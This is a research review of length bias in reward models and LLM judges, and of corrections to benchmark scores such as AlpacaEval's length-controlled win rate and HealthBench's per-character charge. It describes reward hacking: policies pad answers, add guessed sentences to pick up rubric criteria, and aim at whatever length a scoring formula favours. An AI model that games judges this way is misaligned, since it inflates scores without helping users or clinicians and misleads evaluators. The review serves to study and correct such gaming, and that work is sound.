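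In the table, all five models give higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, which seems to contradict the mathematics test. But the RewardBench 2 column pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts may lead to answers that are both longer and better. The last column measures the correlation within each prompt, using 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. This correlation is much weaker, and it is negative for the AllenAI model. It matters more for training with GRPO, which compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Four of the five models would still slightly favour longer answers on such instructions, but Fein and colleagues did not train policies to see how large the effect becomes during training.

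A correction aimed at the pooled correlation can make the within-prompt correlation worse. Fein and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. It reduced the average pooled correlation, ignoring signs, from 0.32 to 0.04. But the within-prompt average rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now penalised length. Removing the direction p (recomputed for general instructions) reduced the within-prompt average to 0.04. This had little effect on overall quality, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%.

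### A separate output for length

Other fixes change how the reward model learns. In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained a large model together with a small one that saw a noisy version of the text. The noise hid the meaning, so the small model could learn little except length. They then discarded the small model and kept the large one, whose rewards were spread more evenly across answers of different lengths.

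Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this within one model. Two outputs, called heads, read the same internal vector, and their sum goes into the pairwise loss. An additional loss pushes length into one head and out of the other:

length loss = |correlation of quality head with length| − correlation of length head with length

The lowest possible value is −1, reached when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output doesn't correlate with length at all. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles so that they draw on different features. During reinforcement learning, only the quality head supplies the reward.

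On a test set of human comparisons, the quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. When people preferred the shorter answer, the quality head scored that answer higher only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model. People chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model scored it higher in about 78% of pairs and the quality head in about 73%. The quality head therefore still tended to score the longer of two answers to the same prompt higher, even though its scores were almost uncorrelated with length across many prompts.

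Training with ODIN did improve the policies. Chen and colleagues trained many policies from Vicuna-7B and compared the best at each average length, so that longer answers could not give a method an advantage. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODIN beat the baselines at every length from 210 tokens up, under two training algorithms, even though the baselines included tuned length penalties. Eight students also preferred its answers to those from an ordinary reward model with a length penalty at all three lengths they compared, although their guidelines listed brevity as a criterion, so their judgments were not neutral about padding.

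### Equal scores across length bins

The correlation between length and reward captures only straight-line relationships, so it could be zero even if a reward model favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a stricter requirement called counterfactual invariance, which means that the reward for an answer should stay the same if only its length changes.

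Nobody can observe the same answer at another length, so Wang, Zhao and colleagues enforce a consequence of this requirement. They sort answers into length bins and add a penalty to the pairwise loss:

total loss = pairwise loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of the difference between their reward distributions

The measure of difference, called maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole distributions, so it also detects curved relationships. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

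They tested both versions with Llama-3 8B and plotted each run's win rate against its answer length. Both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. When reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, those trained with a larger λ placed shorter answers higher, so the penalty works in the intended direction. But a model that ranks short answers higher may have overcorrected.

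The penalty also has a theoretical weakness, because invariance requires equal distributions across bins only if length and real quality are unrelated in the data. If careful writers produce longer and better answers, correct rewards would differ between the bins, and the penalty would push the model away from them.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, let the bias develop before measuring it. They train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. The reward model then resumes training on the pairwise loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so that the small network's predictions stay current as the reward model changes.

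The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too low for short answers or too high for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues compared their method against a length penalty and against ODIN on the helpful-and-harmless data, where people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The last column gives approximate values derived from the accuracies.

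| Base model | Reward model | Accuracy, longer preferred | Accuracy, shorter preferred | Overall accuracy | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% | 69% |
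| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% | 66% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% | 63% |
| Gemma2-9B | Bias fitting | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 54% |

Bias fitting came closest to equal accuracy on both kinds of pair, with little change in overall accuracy. With Qwen, it picked the longer answer about as often as people did, and with Gemma, slightly less often.

Zhao and colleagues then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on them with DPO. With Qwen, bias fitting cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the length-corrected win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%, while ODIN reached 58.9% with 244 tokens. Scores on two other benchmarks rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues tested DPO and picking the best of eight answers, but left out PPO because of its cost. The method has therefore not yet been tested in training that can exploit a reward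 model's weaknesses over thousands of policy updates.

### Credit for useful detail

Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero. People often prefer a thorough explanation, and some ask for a long one, so an accurate reward model would score such answers higher.

Correcting scores for length can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose a perfect grader gives one point for each useful fact, each fact takes 20 tokens, and answers also contain padding, which earns nothing. Across answers, the amount of padding has the same standard deviation as the amount of text spent on facts and is independent of it. The straight line that best predicts score from length then rises by 0.025 points per token. Subtracting this line brings the correlation between score and length to zero, but it also reduces the value of a fact to 1 − 20 × 0.025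 = 0.5 points, and a fact that takes 40 tokens to explain is worth nothing. If the standard deviation of padding were half as large, the line would be steeper and a 20-token fact would be worth 0.2 points.

This grader had no length bias. If it had added 0.01 points per token, the line would have been steeper by that amount and the corrected scores would have been the same. The correction removes everything that length can predict, whether it came from bias or from content. It does at least penalize padding, since 20 extra tokens without a fact now lower the score by half a point.

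The measured harm has been smaller than this example might suggest. Overall accuracy barely changed under ODIN or bias fitting, and policies trained with them won more comparisons. But their tests used general instructions, with average answers of roughly 115 to 270 tokens, and some medical answers need to be longer, as the haemophilia case showed. Among the newer models, the AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points when correct mathematics solutions were padded, which shows that the harm can be large.

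Fein and colleagues use a better target than zero correlation. They hold correctness fixed, vary the length, and require that length alone not make a wrong answer win. A longer answer can still earn more if it contains more. This standard is easy to apply in mathematics, where anyone can check that the padded solution reaches the same result. For open-ended answers, someone must first decide whether the added text is padding or useful detail, which they acknowledge is harder to measure.

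## Do LLM judges pay for length or for coverage?

As with reward models, it is hard to tell whether LLM judges favour length or content. Longer answers often contain more information, so a judge that usually picks the longer of two answers may just be picking the better one. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of length and content in several ways.

| Test | What stays the same | What a preference for the longer answer suggests |
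|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase the answer | The information | The judge rewards length |
| Pad it with elaboration | The facts | The judge rewards length, unless the elaboration helps the reader |
| Cut off the end | The part that remains | The judge recognises a complete answer, or rewards length |
| Compare the judge with people | The two answers | A bias, if the judge prefers length more than people do |
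| Compare terse and wordy writers | The question and the rubric | A bias, if the wordy answers cover no more of the rubric |

### Rephrased lists and copied answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe an early test, the "repetitive list" attack, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 model answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. Each answer contained a numbered list, which GPT-4 rephrased without adding information. The researchers then put the rephrased list before the original, so a five-item list, for example, grew to ten items. A judge failed if it rated the longer answer above the original answer.

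Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three correctly called a tie between two identical answers. But the attack changed the wording as well as the length. GPT-4 wrote the new versions of the items and may have improved some of them, so the two weaker judges may have preferred the new wording. GPT-4's result is easier to interpret because it rejected most of the longer answers even though they contained its own phrasing.

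In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) lengthened GPT-4's answers by copying each one three times over, which added no new wording. When GPT-4 compared the copied answers with ordinary GPT-4 answers, the copied ones won less than half the time.

These judges are old, but the results show that an overall verdict can take repetition into account. A judge that returns a yes or no for each criterion can't deduct for repetition unless a criterion covers it, even if the judge detects it. So even if a judge doesn't favor copied text when comparing two answers, repetition may not lower a policy's reward under a rubric.

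### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on padded and truncated answers. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words on average) meant to elaborate without adding facts. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut comprehensive answers from about 485 words to about 182, always at the end of a sentence.

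A judge's bias on the padded pairs is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. If a judge preferred the longer answer in 32 of 50 pairs, the shorter in 10 and neither in 8, its bias would be (32 − 10)/50, or +0.44.

| Judge | Padded pairs, simple prompt | Padded pairs, reasoning first | Padded pairs, reasoning and rubric | Truncated pairs: preferred the complete answer |
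|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The last column, for the simple prompt, shows that no judge generally preferred short answers. It can't rule out a bias towards long ones, because a judge that always chose the longer text would score 100%. The padded pairs test for that bias, and the judges differ on them. With only 50 pairs, chance alone can shift a score by almost 0.3 in either direction. That could explain the slight preferences of GPT-4o and Claude for shorter answers, but the biases of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance.

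More elaborate prompts did not remove the bias. With those prompts, GPT-4o and Claude leaned towards the longer answer. The prompt in the fourth column used five general criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning. Soumik suggests that such prompts may lead GPT-4o to judge the longer answer more thorough. That prompt also asked for reasoning, and Soumik ran it with the answers in both orders, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the criteria.

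The padded pairs also control content less well than Soumik intended. In 16 of the 50, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these by actual length, so the longer answer in those pairs was the original. Even where the padding worked, a 178-word answer may explain a point better than a 64-word one, and Soumik did not report what people thought of these pairs.

Formatting had a larger effect than padding on four of the five judges. When Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and lists, every judge except GPT-4o clearly preferred the markdown, with biases from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred the markdown only 57% of the time. Long answers often have more headings and lists, so some of the apparent preference for length in ordinary answers may be a preference for formatting.

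*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench. The largest bias was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005. These figures come from one set of grading instructions and a different measure of bias, so they are not directly comparable with Soumik's. According to the paper, they should not be generalised to other tasks or rubrics.

### People as the standard

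In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had the small model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders and almost always chose the longer one when the difference in length was large. Saito and colleagues caution that this does not establish a bias. They had no ground truth, since nobody can say objectively which of two travel blogs is better, and the longer answers may have been better.

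They therefore compared GPT-4's choices with people's choices on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people who had preferred the longer answer, but much less often with people who had preferred the shorter one. They define the bias as

bias = disagreement rate when people preferred the shorter answer − disagreement rate when people preferred the longer answer

The bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. By this measure, the Gemma2-9B reward model that Zhao and colleagues tested on the same dataset without length correction would score 0.333, about the same as GPT-4.

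Even a perfect judge can score above zero on this measure, because people make mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people pick the better answer 75% of the time. They will be right 82% of the time when they choose the longer answer, but only 67% of the time when they choose the shorter one. A judge that always picked the better answer would then have a bias of 0.15, the difference between those two rates. Mistakes on this scale would explain less than half of GPT-4's score.

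In *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025), all the audio models tested as judges preferred the longer reply in pairs that people had rated as ties. The replies were spoken versions of chatbot answers, and the transcripts in each pair differed by at least five tokens. This preference had little effect on GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of whole systems, which still correlated above 0.9 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues explain that the bias mainly affects close comparisons, and ties made up only about a fifth of their data.

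People favour longer answers too. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human judgments of answers in ten Indian languages and had GPT-4 make the same comparisons. Both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more than GPT-4. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened beyond 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect some of the longest answers contained gibberish. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that an answer's length on MT-Bench correlated strongly with how often it won, for both GPT-4 and expert annotators.

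*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B's essay scores followed length less closely than human scores did on one dataset, and more closely on another.

An LLM judge that favours length no more than people do is a faithful substitute for human raters, but it is still biased towards length if length itself sways those raters.

### Desirability and information

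Hu and colleagues explain judges' preference for longer answers by treating an answer's perceived quality as the sum of two parts. The first, desirability, covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer. They estimate it with a measure of entropy, and it usually grows with length. On this account, a longer answer tends to win because it contains more information, and repeating text doesn't help.

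To test the first part, they had GPT-4 write answers with roughly the same information mass as its ordinary ones but with a defect, such as contradictions, flawed logic or broad, unrelated details. These answers lost most of their comparisons. To test the second, they asked for concise or detailed answers without changing the other instructions. As judge, GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones.

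Human raters agreed with GPT-4. Hu and colleagues recruited 25 people with expertise in language models, who compared the same answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 reference answers. The detailed answers won 61.6% of these comparisons and the concise ones 10.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.8% and 16.0%, so people penalised brevity slightly more than the model did.

GPT-4 also wrote answers within set ranges of length, which competed with reference answers averaging 364 words.

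| Average length (words) | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
| 913 | 67.0% |

As answers grew from 708 to 913 words, entropy kept rising but the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as when very long answers become less consistent. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports a similar rise in ratings at shorter lengths. A GPT-4-Turbo judge rated debaters higher as their set argument length increased from 100 to 200 and then 300 words, but the paper describes the shorter arguments as more truthful.

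The weak point in this account is its use of entropy to measure information. Entropy reflects how varied a text is, not how much of it is true or useful. A list of six guessed causes of acidosis would probably have a higher entropy than one well-supported diagnosis, but it could be worse advice. The experiments support the claim that GPT-4 did not reward length alone, but they don't show how much of the additional information merited a win. In most of them, GPT-4 was also the writer, the reference and the judge.

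### Longer answers under a rubric

A rubric specifies what the judge should look for, which could leave less room for a general preference for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) examined this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each question at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times. The rubrics contained the examining board's official answer if it had published one, and scoring criteria if available.

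Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score ranged from +0.60 to +0.74 across the six judges. This may not reflect a strong length bias, because Sonnet 5 wrote answers 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same.

| Writer | Average length (characters) | Average score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, low effort | about 230 | 0.790 |
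| Luna, high effort | 234 | 0.934 |
| Luna, all three levels | about 230 | 0.868 |
| Sonnet 5, high effort | 538 | 0.879 |
| Sonnet 5, all three levels | about 520 | 0.875 |

Luna's score rose by 0.143 with greater effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. Lin concludes that the judges rewarded coverage of the rubric. Among answers to the same question, more complete ones are usually longer, but a wordy writer can use more text to make the same points.

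A judge that ignores length can produce both patterns. Suppose a rubric lists four equally weighted points, and the terse writer needs 50 characters per point while the wordy writer needs 115.

| Points covered | Terse writer's length | Wordy writer's length | Score for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 230 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 150 | 345 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 200 | 460 | 1.00 |

Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is +0.48, and it comes entirely from coverage. Each writer's longer answers score higher, but both writers average 0.75 even though one writes 2.3 times as much.

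Lin's correlations were higher than the one in this example, so Sonnet's longer answers may have scored slightly higher on many questions and lower by a wider margin on a few. Equal averages would not show this pattern.

The experiment has other limits. It compares the habits of only two model families, and no human examiner marked the answers. Average scores were close to the maximum, so longer answers had little room to score higher. The scores also depended mostly on the official answers. On the 12 questions where Lin varied the rubric, removing the criteria but keeping any official answer made no measurable difference. Removing both raised scores by 0.074 and made the judges agree less. Lin reports the length comparison only for the full rubrics, so the result may not hold for tasks without an official answer, which are common in rubric training.

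*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that longer medical answers scored higher, which at first seems to contradict Lin's result. On one set of questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 points higher and a rank 1.31 places better. On simulated medical conversations, it was associated with a score 0.68 to 1.23 points higher. The analysis compared answers to the same question under the same judge and adjusted for which model had written them.

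That adjustment removes the differences between terse and wordy writers, which are Lin's main evidence, and leaves only the difference between each writer's longer and shorter answers. In the invented example, this difference comes only from coverage, but an analysis of length alone would still find that longer answers score higher. The medical result is therefore compatible with Lin's. It shows that longer answers tend to get higher rubric scores, but not that padding an answer would raise its score.

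Length also made little difference in *NoeVera* (2026), where two judges from different model families graded several AI systems against rubrics. A statistical adjustment for length moved the scores by less than 0.01 and left every ranking unchanged. The rubrics gave credit for correct and suitably qualified decisions, so a system could not raise its score much by mentioning more topics.

### From ordinary writers to a trained policy

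Lin's experiment did not train Luna or Sonnet 5 on the scores, so their answer lengths reflected existing tendencies. Training would have steered Sonnet's additional words towards the rubric.

Suppose an untrained writer adds 100 sentences across many answers. Five raise the score by 0.1 each and the other 95 have no effect, so the average gain is 0.005 per sentence, which is probably too small to detect by comparing two writers. During training, answers with one of those five kinds of sentence score higher than others in their group, and the policy learns to write more such sentences. The average value of extra text in ordinary answers can therefore be close to zero even though the judge strongly rewards adding particular kinds of text.

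Rewarding only coverage still encourages longer answers, because covering another point takes more words. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, medical answers grew to 2.8 times their original length even under GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate of the two training judges. Judges add to the incentive when they credit an answer for individual criteria it doesn't meet.

Researchers could test this directly by taking answers from a trained policy, deleting every sentence that does not help to meet a criterion, and having the training judge grade the shorter versions. An unchanged score would mean that the deleted text had not raised it. If the score fell, the judge must have given credit for text that the researchers considered padding.

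A slight length bias can matter more in training than in evaluation. It decides only close comparisons on a leaderboard, as Manakul and colleagues found with ties. But close scores are common in a rollout group because all the answers come from the same policy, and GRPO's normalisation can turn a lead of 0.01 into a large advantage.

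## Correcting evaluation scores for length

If longer answers tend to score higher, a benchmark that compares a terse model with a wordy one is partly measuring length. Some evaluators therefore correct the scores, either by estimating which answer the judge would have preferred at equal length or by deducting a fixed number of points for each extra character.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

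AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the model's answer with an answer from a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

probability of a win = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

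The function σ is the one that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the overall gap in quality between the model and the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions suiting the model better than others. The length term is

length term = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ standard deviation of the length differences)

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further text hardly changes the prediction. The regression estimates φ separately for each model. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, predict the model's probability of winning on each instruction and average these probabilities.

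Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76 and the predicted win rate is σ(0.56), or 64%. At equal length, the predicted win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily they could manipulate the score by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose. They compared the resulting answers with the ones it gave without either instruction.

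| Request to GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be verbose | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Asking a model for verbose answers raised its ordinary score by 14 points and its corrected score by less than 2. Asking for concise answers still lowered the corrected score by 8 points, but some of that loss may be deserved, because a model told to be brief may leave out useful things.

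The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the regression removed more distortion than real quality, at least as those voters judge it, though they may also favor longer answers.

The regression still can't separate the effect of length from the effects of whatever varies with it. If a model writes longer answers to the instructions where it has more useful content to add, φ captures part of the effect of that content, and the correction removes it. A linear correction to a reward model has the same flaw.

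### A charge per character

HealthBench grades each answer against a rubric, with no baseline answer to compare it with. OpenAI corrects its scores with a simpler rule, which it set out in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company acknowledges that longer answers may contain valuable information. But developers can also use them to "artificially increase scores" without making a model safer or more useful. The rule is

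adjusted score = raw score − charge × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is the number of characters in the final answer. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them.

OpenAI set the length penalty by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and estimating how the score changed with length, assuming a linear relationship. Comparing a model with itself holds its knowledge fixed. For example, if a model scored 55 with answers of 2,000 characters and 61 with answers of 3,000, the slope would be 3 points per 500 characters.

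| Benchmark | Charge per 500 characters (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Professional, requests from clinicians | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus, criteria that physicians agreed on | 0.20 |

The differences make sense. On HealthBench Hard, models miss most of the available points, so a longer answer can gain more. On HealthBench Consensus, OpenAI's models already score about 95, and the criteria test important decisions that a longer answer doesn't necessarily get right.

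GPT-5.1's answers on HealthBench averaged 4,222 characters, which is 2,222 above the neutral point. The deduction is 2.99 × 2,222/500 = 13.3 points, so its score falls from 64.2 to 50.9.

| Model | Raw score | Average length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
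| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score of the five models and the lowest adjusted one. Its answers were 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's but scored only 1.1 points higher, or about 0.4 points per 500 characters. That is a seventh of the increase predicted from OpenAI's slope. The two models differ in more than length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text, but it explains why GPT-5.1 fell so far after the correction.

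The length deduction is small for a single sentence. On HealthBench, it is 0.6 points per 100 characters. The remark that a base deficit of −40 indicates severe acidosis earns 2 of the 22 positive points on the acidosis rubric, or 9.1 points out of 100. Adding a sentence that guesses at such a criterion therefore raises the expected adjusted score if the guess has more than about a 7% chance of success, assuming it risks no penalty. Without the length deduction, any chance would be enough. The deduction also does little to discourage vital advice. Telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the haemophilia answer's score by 80 points, while the added length would have lowered it by about half a point.

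Because the length penalty matches the average score gain from extra text, a typical model's adjusted score should stay about the same at any verbosity setting. Writing more lowers a model's adjusted score only if the additional text adds less than the average gain, and still raises it if the text adds more.

### How much depends on the slope

The neutral point has no effect on comparisons between models, because moving it from 2,000 to 3,000 characters would add the same 6 points to every HealthBench score. The slope does affect comparisons, because it determines how many points the correction applies for a given difference in length.

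OpenAI kept the same four length penalties in two later reports, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). On HealthBench, GPT-5.6 Sol has a raw score of 55.6 with answers averaging 1,764 characters, and GPT-6 Astra has 56.9 with 1,760. Both raw scores are lower than those of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but both adjusted scores are higher than GPT-5.5's, and Astra's is also higher than GPT-5's. For any two models, the penalty rate that would make their adjusted scores equal is the difference in raw score divided by the difference in average length.

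| Shorter answers | Longer answers | Raw scores | Adjusted scores | Charge at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | 63.1 and 64.2 | 57.7 and 50.9 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.1 | 55.7 and 64.2 | 54.0 and 50.9 | 2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 55.6 and 58.4 | 57.0 and 56.5 | 2.55 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 | 56.9 and 63.1 | 58.3 and 57.7 | 2.71 |

GPT-5.1 scores below GPT-5 under almost any reasonable length penalty, but the last two results depend more on the penalty's exact size. If the right penalty were 2.5 instead of 2.99, GPT-5.5 would stay ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5 would stay ahead of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI publishes the penalties without margins of error, so small differences in adjusted scores mean little when the models' answers differ in length.

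The result is clearer on HealthBench Professional, where GPT-6 Astra scores 68.2 before the length adjustment and 64.7 after it, compared with 51.0 and 46.2 for GPT-5. Astra's answers are also shorter, so it would lead under any length penalty. OpenAI recommends this benchmark for tracking progress among the strongest models because it believes the original HealthBench is approaching a limit set by noise.

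A separate experiment shows how much the slope can vary between models. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI systems on written clinical cases and on laboratory reports from real patients, all in Chinese. A judge marked each criterion of a physician-written rubric. An answer's score was the share of positive points it earned, or zero if it contained any of the serious safety errors on the rubric.

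To measure the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation of the same cases. The median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. The researchers fitted a line through the three average scores for each model and type of case. The table gives the slopes in OpenAI's units, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

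| Type of case | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 284 clinical cases | 3.96 (2.78–5.18) | 2.10 (1.19–3.01) |
| 122 laboratory reports | 2.59 (1.63–3.57) | 2.86 (1.67–4.16) |

All four slopes are positive, so longer answers scored higher even though a single safety error could reduce the whole score to zero. Such errors were rare, so the expected loss from extra text was small. The average slope is 2.88 points per 500 characters. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 2.99 for HealthBench, because a Chinese character usually carries more information than an English letter.

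On the clinical cases, DeepSeek's slope is nearly twice Qwen's, so an average length correction would be too small for DeepSeek and too large for Qwen. OpenAI's models may differ less from one another, but a correction estimated on them could easily be wrong for another company's model by more than the margins in the last two rows of the comparison above.

Zhao and colleagues applied their average slope to all ten systems. The ranking on laboratory reports did not change. On the clinical cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The researchers treat the adjusted scores as a check on how sensitive the ranking is to length, since they estimated the slope on only two systems. This is sensible, because a lead is more convincing if it survives the correction, and the answers need a closer look if it doesn't.

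### What the slope measures

Zhao and colleagues also point out that their slope doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. A model asked for a detailed interpretation may add both a missing calculation and a redundant summary. OpenAI's verbosity settings have the same problem, so its length penalty can also remove credit for useful content.

The length penalty can also be justified by the time readers spend on long answers. A clinician who has to find the dose in 4,000 characters is worse off than one who finds it in 1,000, even if every sentence is true. OpenAI also notes that unnecessarily long responses can be less useful to users and clinicians. But the verbosity experiment doesn't measure this burden on readers. The penalty is twenty times as large on HealthBench Hard as on HealthBench Consensus because extra text raises scores more there, although a reader's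 time is worth the same on both. To base the penalty on readers' needs, researchers would have to ask readers how much detail they want.

The linear rule also doesn't account for how a model distributes its text. A model that answers simple questions in 500 characters and complex ones in 3,500 loses as many points as a model that always writes 2,000. Adapting the length to the question helps only if it raises the raw score. The rule also cannot hold at every length, because a rubric has a limited number of points. The average medical answer in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reached about 11,700 characters after rubric training. At HealthBench's rate, an answer of that length would lose 58 points, which is as much as most of OpenAI's models score.

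### Bonuses for short answers and aiming at the charge

An answer shorter than the neutral length gains points regardless of its content. So far, these gains have been small. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 1,760 characters on HealthBench, which raised its score by 1.4 points, and 1,697 characters on HealthBench Hard, which raised its score by 2.4 points.

The bonus for short answers can reward even an empty one. Applied literally, OpenAI's rule would give an empty answer 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard, before deductions for any negative criteria it triggered by leaving something out. On the laboratory reports, the formula of Zhao and colleagues would give an empty answer about 0.10, more than half the raw score of the weakest system, unless the judge counted the omissions as safety errors. Penalizing long answers without giving short ones a bonus would avoid this.

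A developer can also train a model to write at the length the benchmark's formula favors, even if a particular patient or doctor needs a longer or shorter answer. Suppose a model's raw HealthBench score is 54 at 1,500 characters, 58 at 2,000, 60.5 at 2,500 and 62 at 3,000. The adjusted scores are 57.0, 58.0, 57.5 and 56.0, so the model scores best at about 2,000 characters. With the smaller length penalty in HealthBench Professional, the best length for the same raw scores would be 2,500 to 3,000 characters.

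OpenAI doesn't give models the details of the length penalty in their prompts. This prevents a model from reading the rule and adjusting its answers during the test, but a developer who knows the published penalty can still train a model toward a particular length. The average HealthBench answer from OpenAI's own models shrank from 4,222 characters with GPT-5.1 to 1,760 with GPT-6 Astra. Most of that decline had already happened by GPT-5.4, which came before the April report, so it is not clear that the penalty caused it.

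When a developer removes padding to reduce the length penalty, readers benefit. But the penalty lowers the score for all text that earns no credit, whether or not it is useful, so a model may also drop a warning or an explanation that the rubric doesn't cover.

### A corrected score and an uncorrected policy

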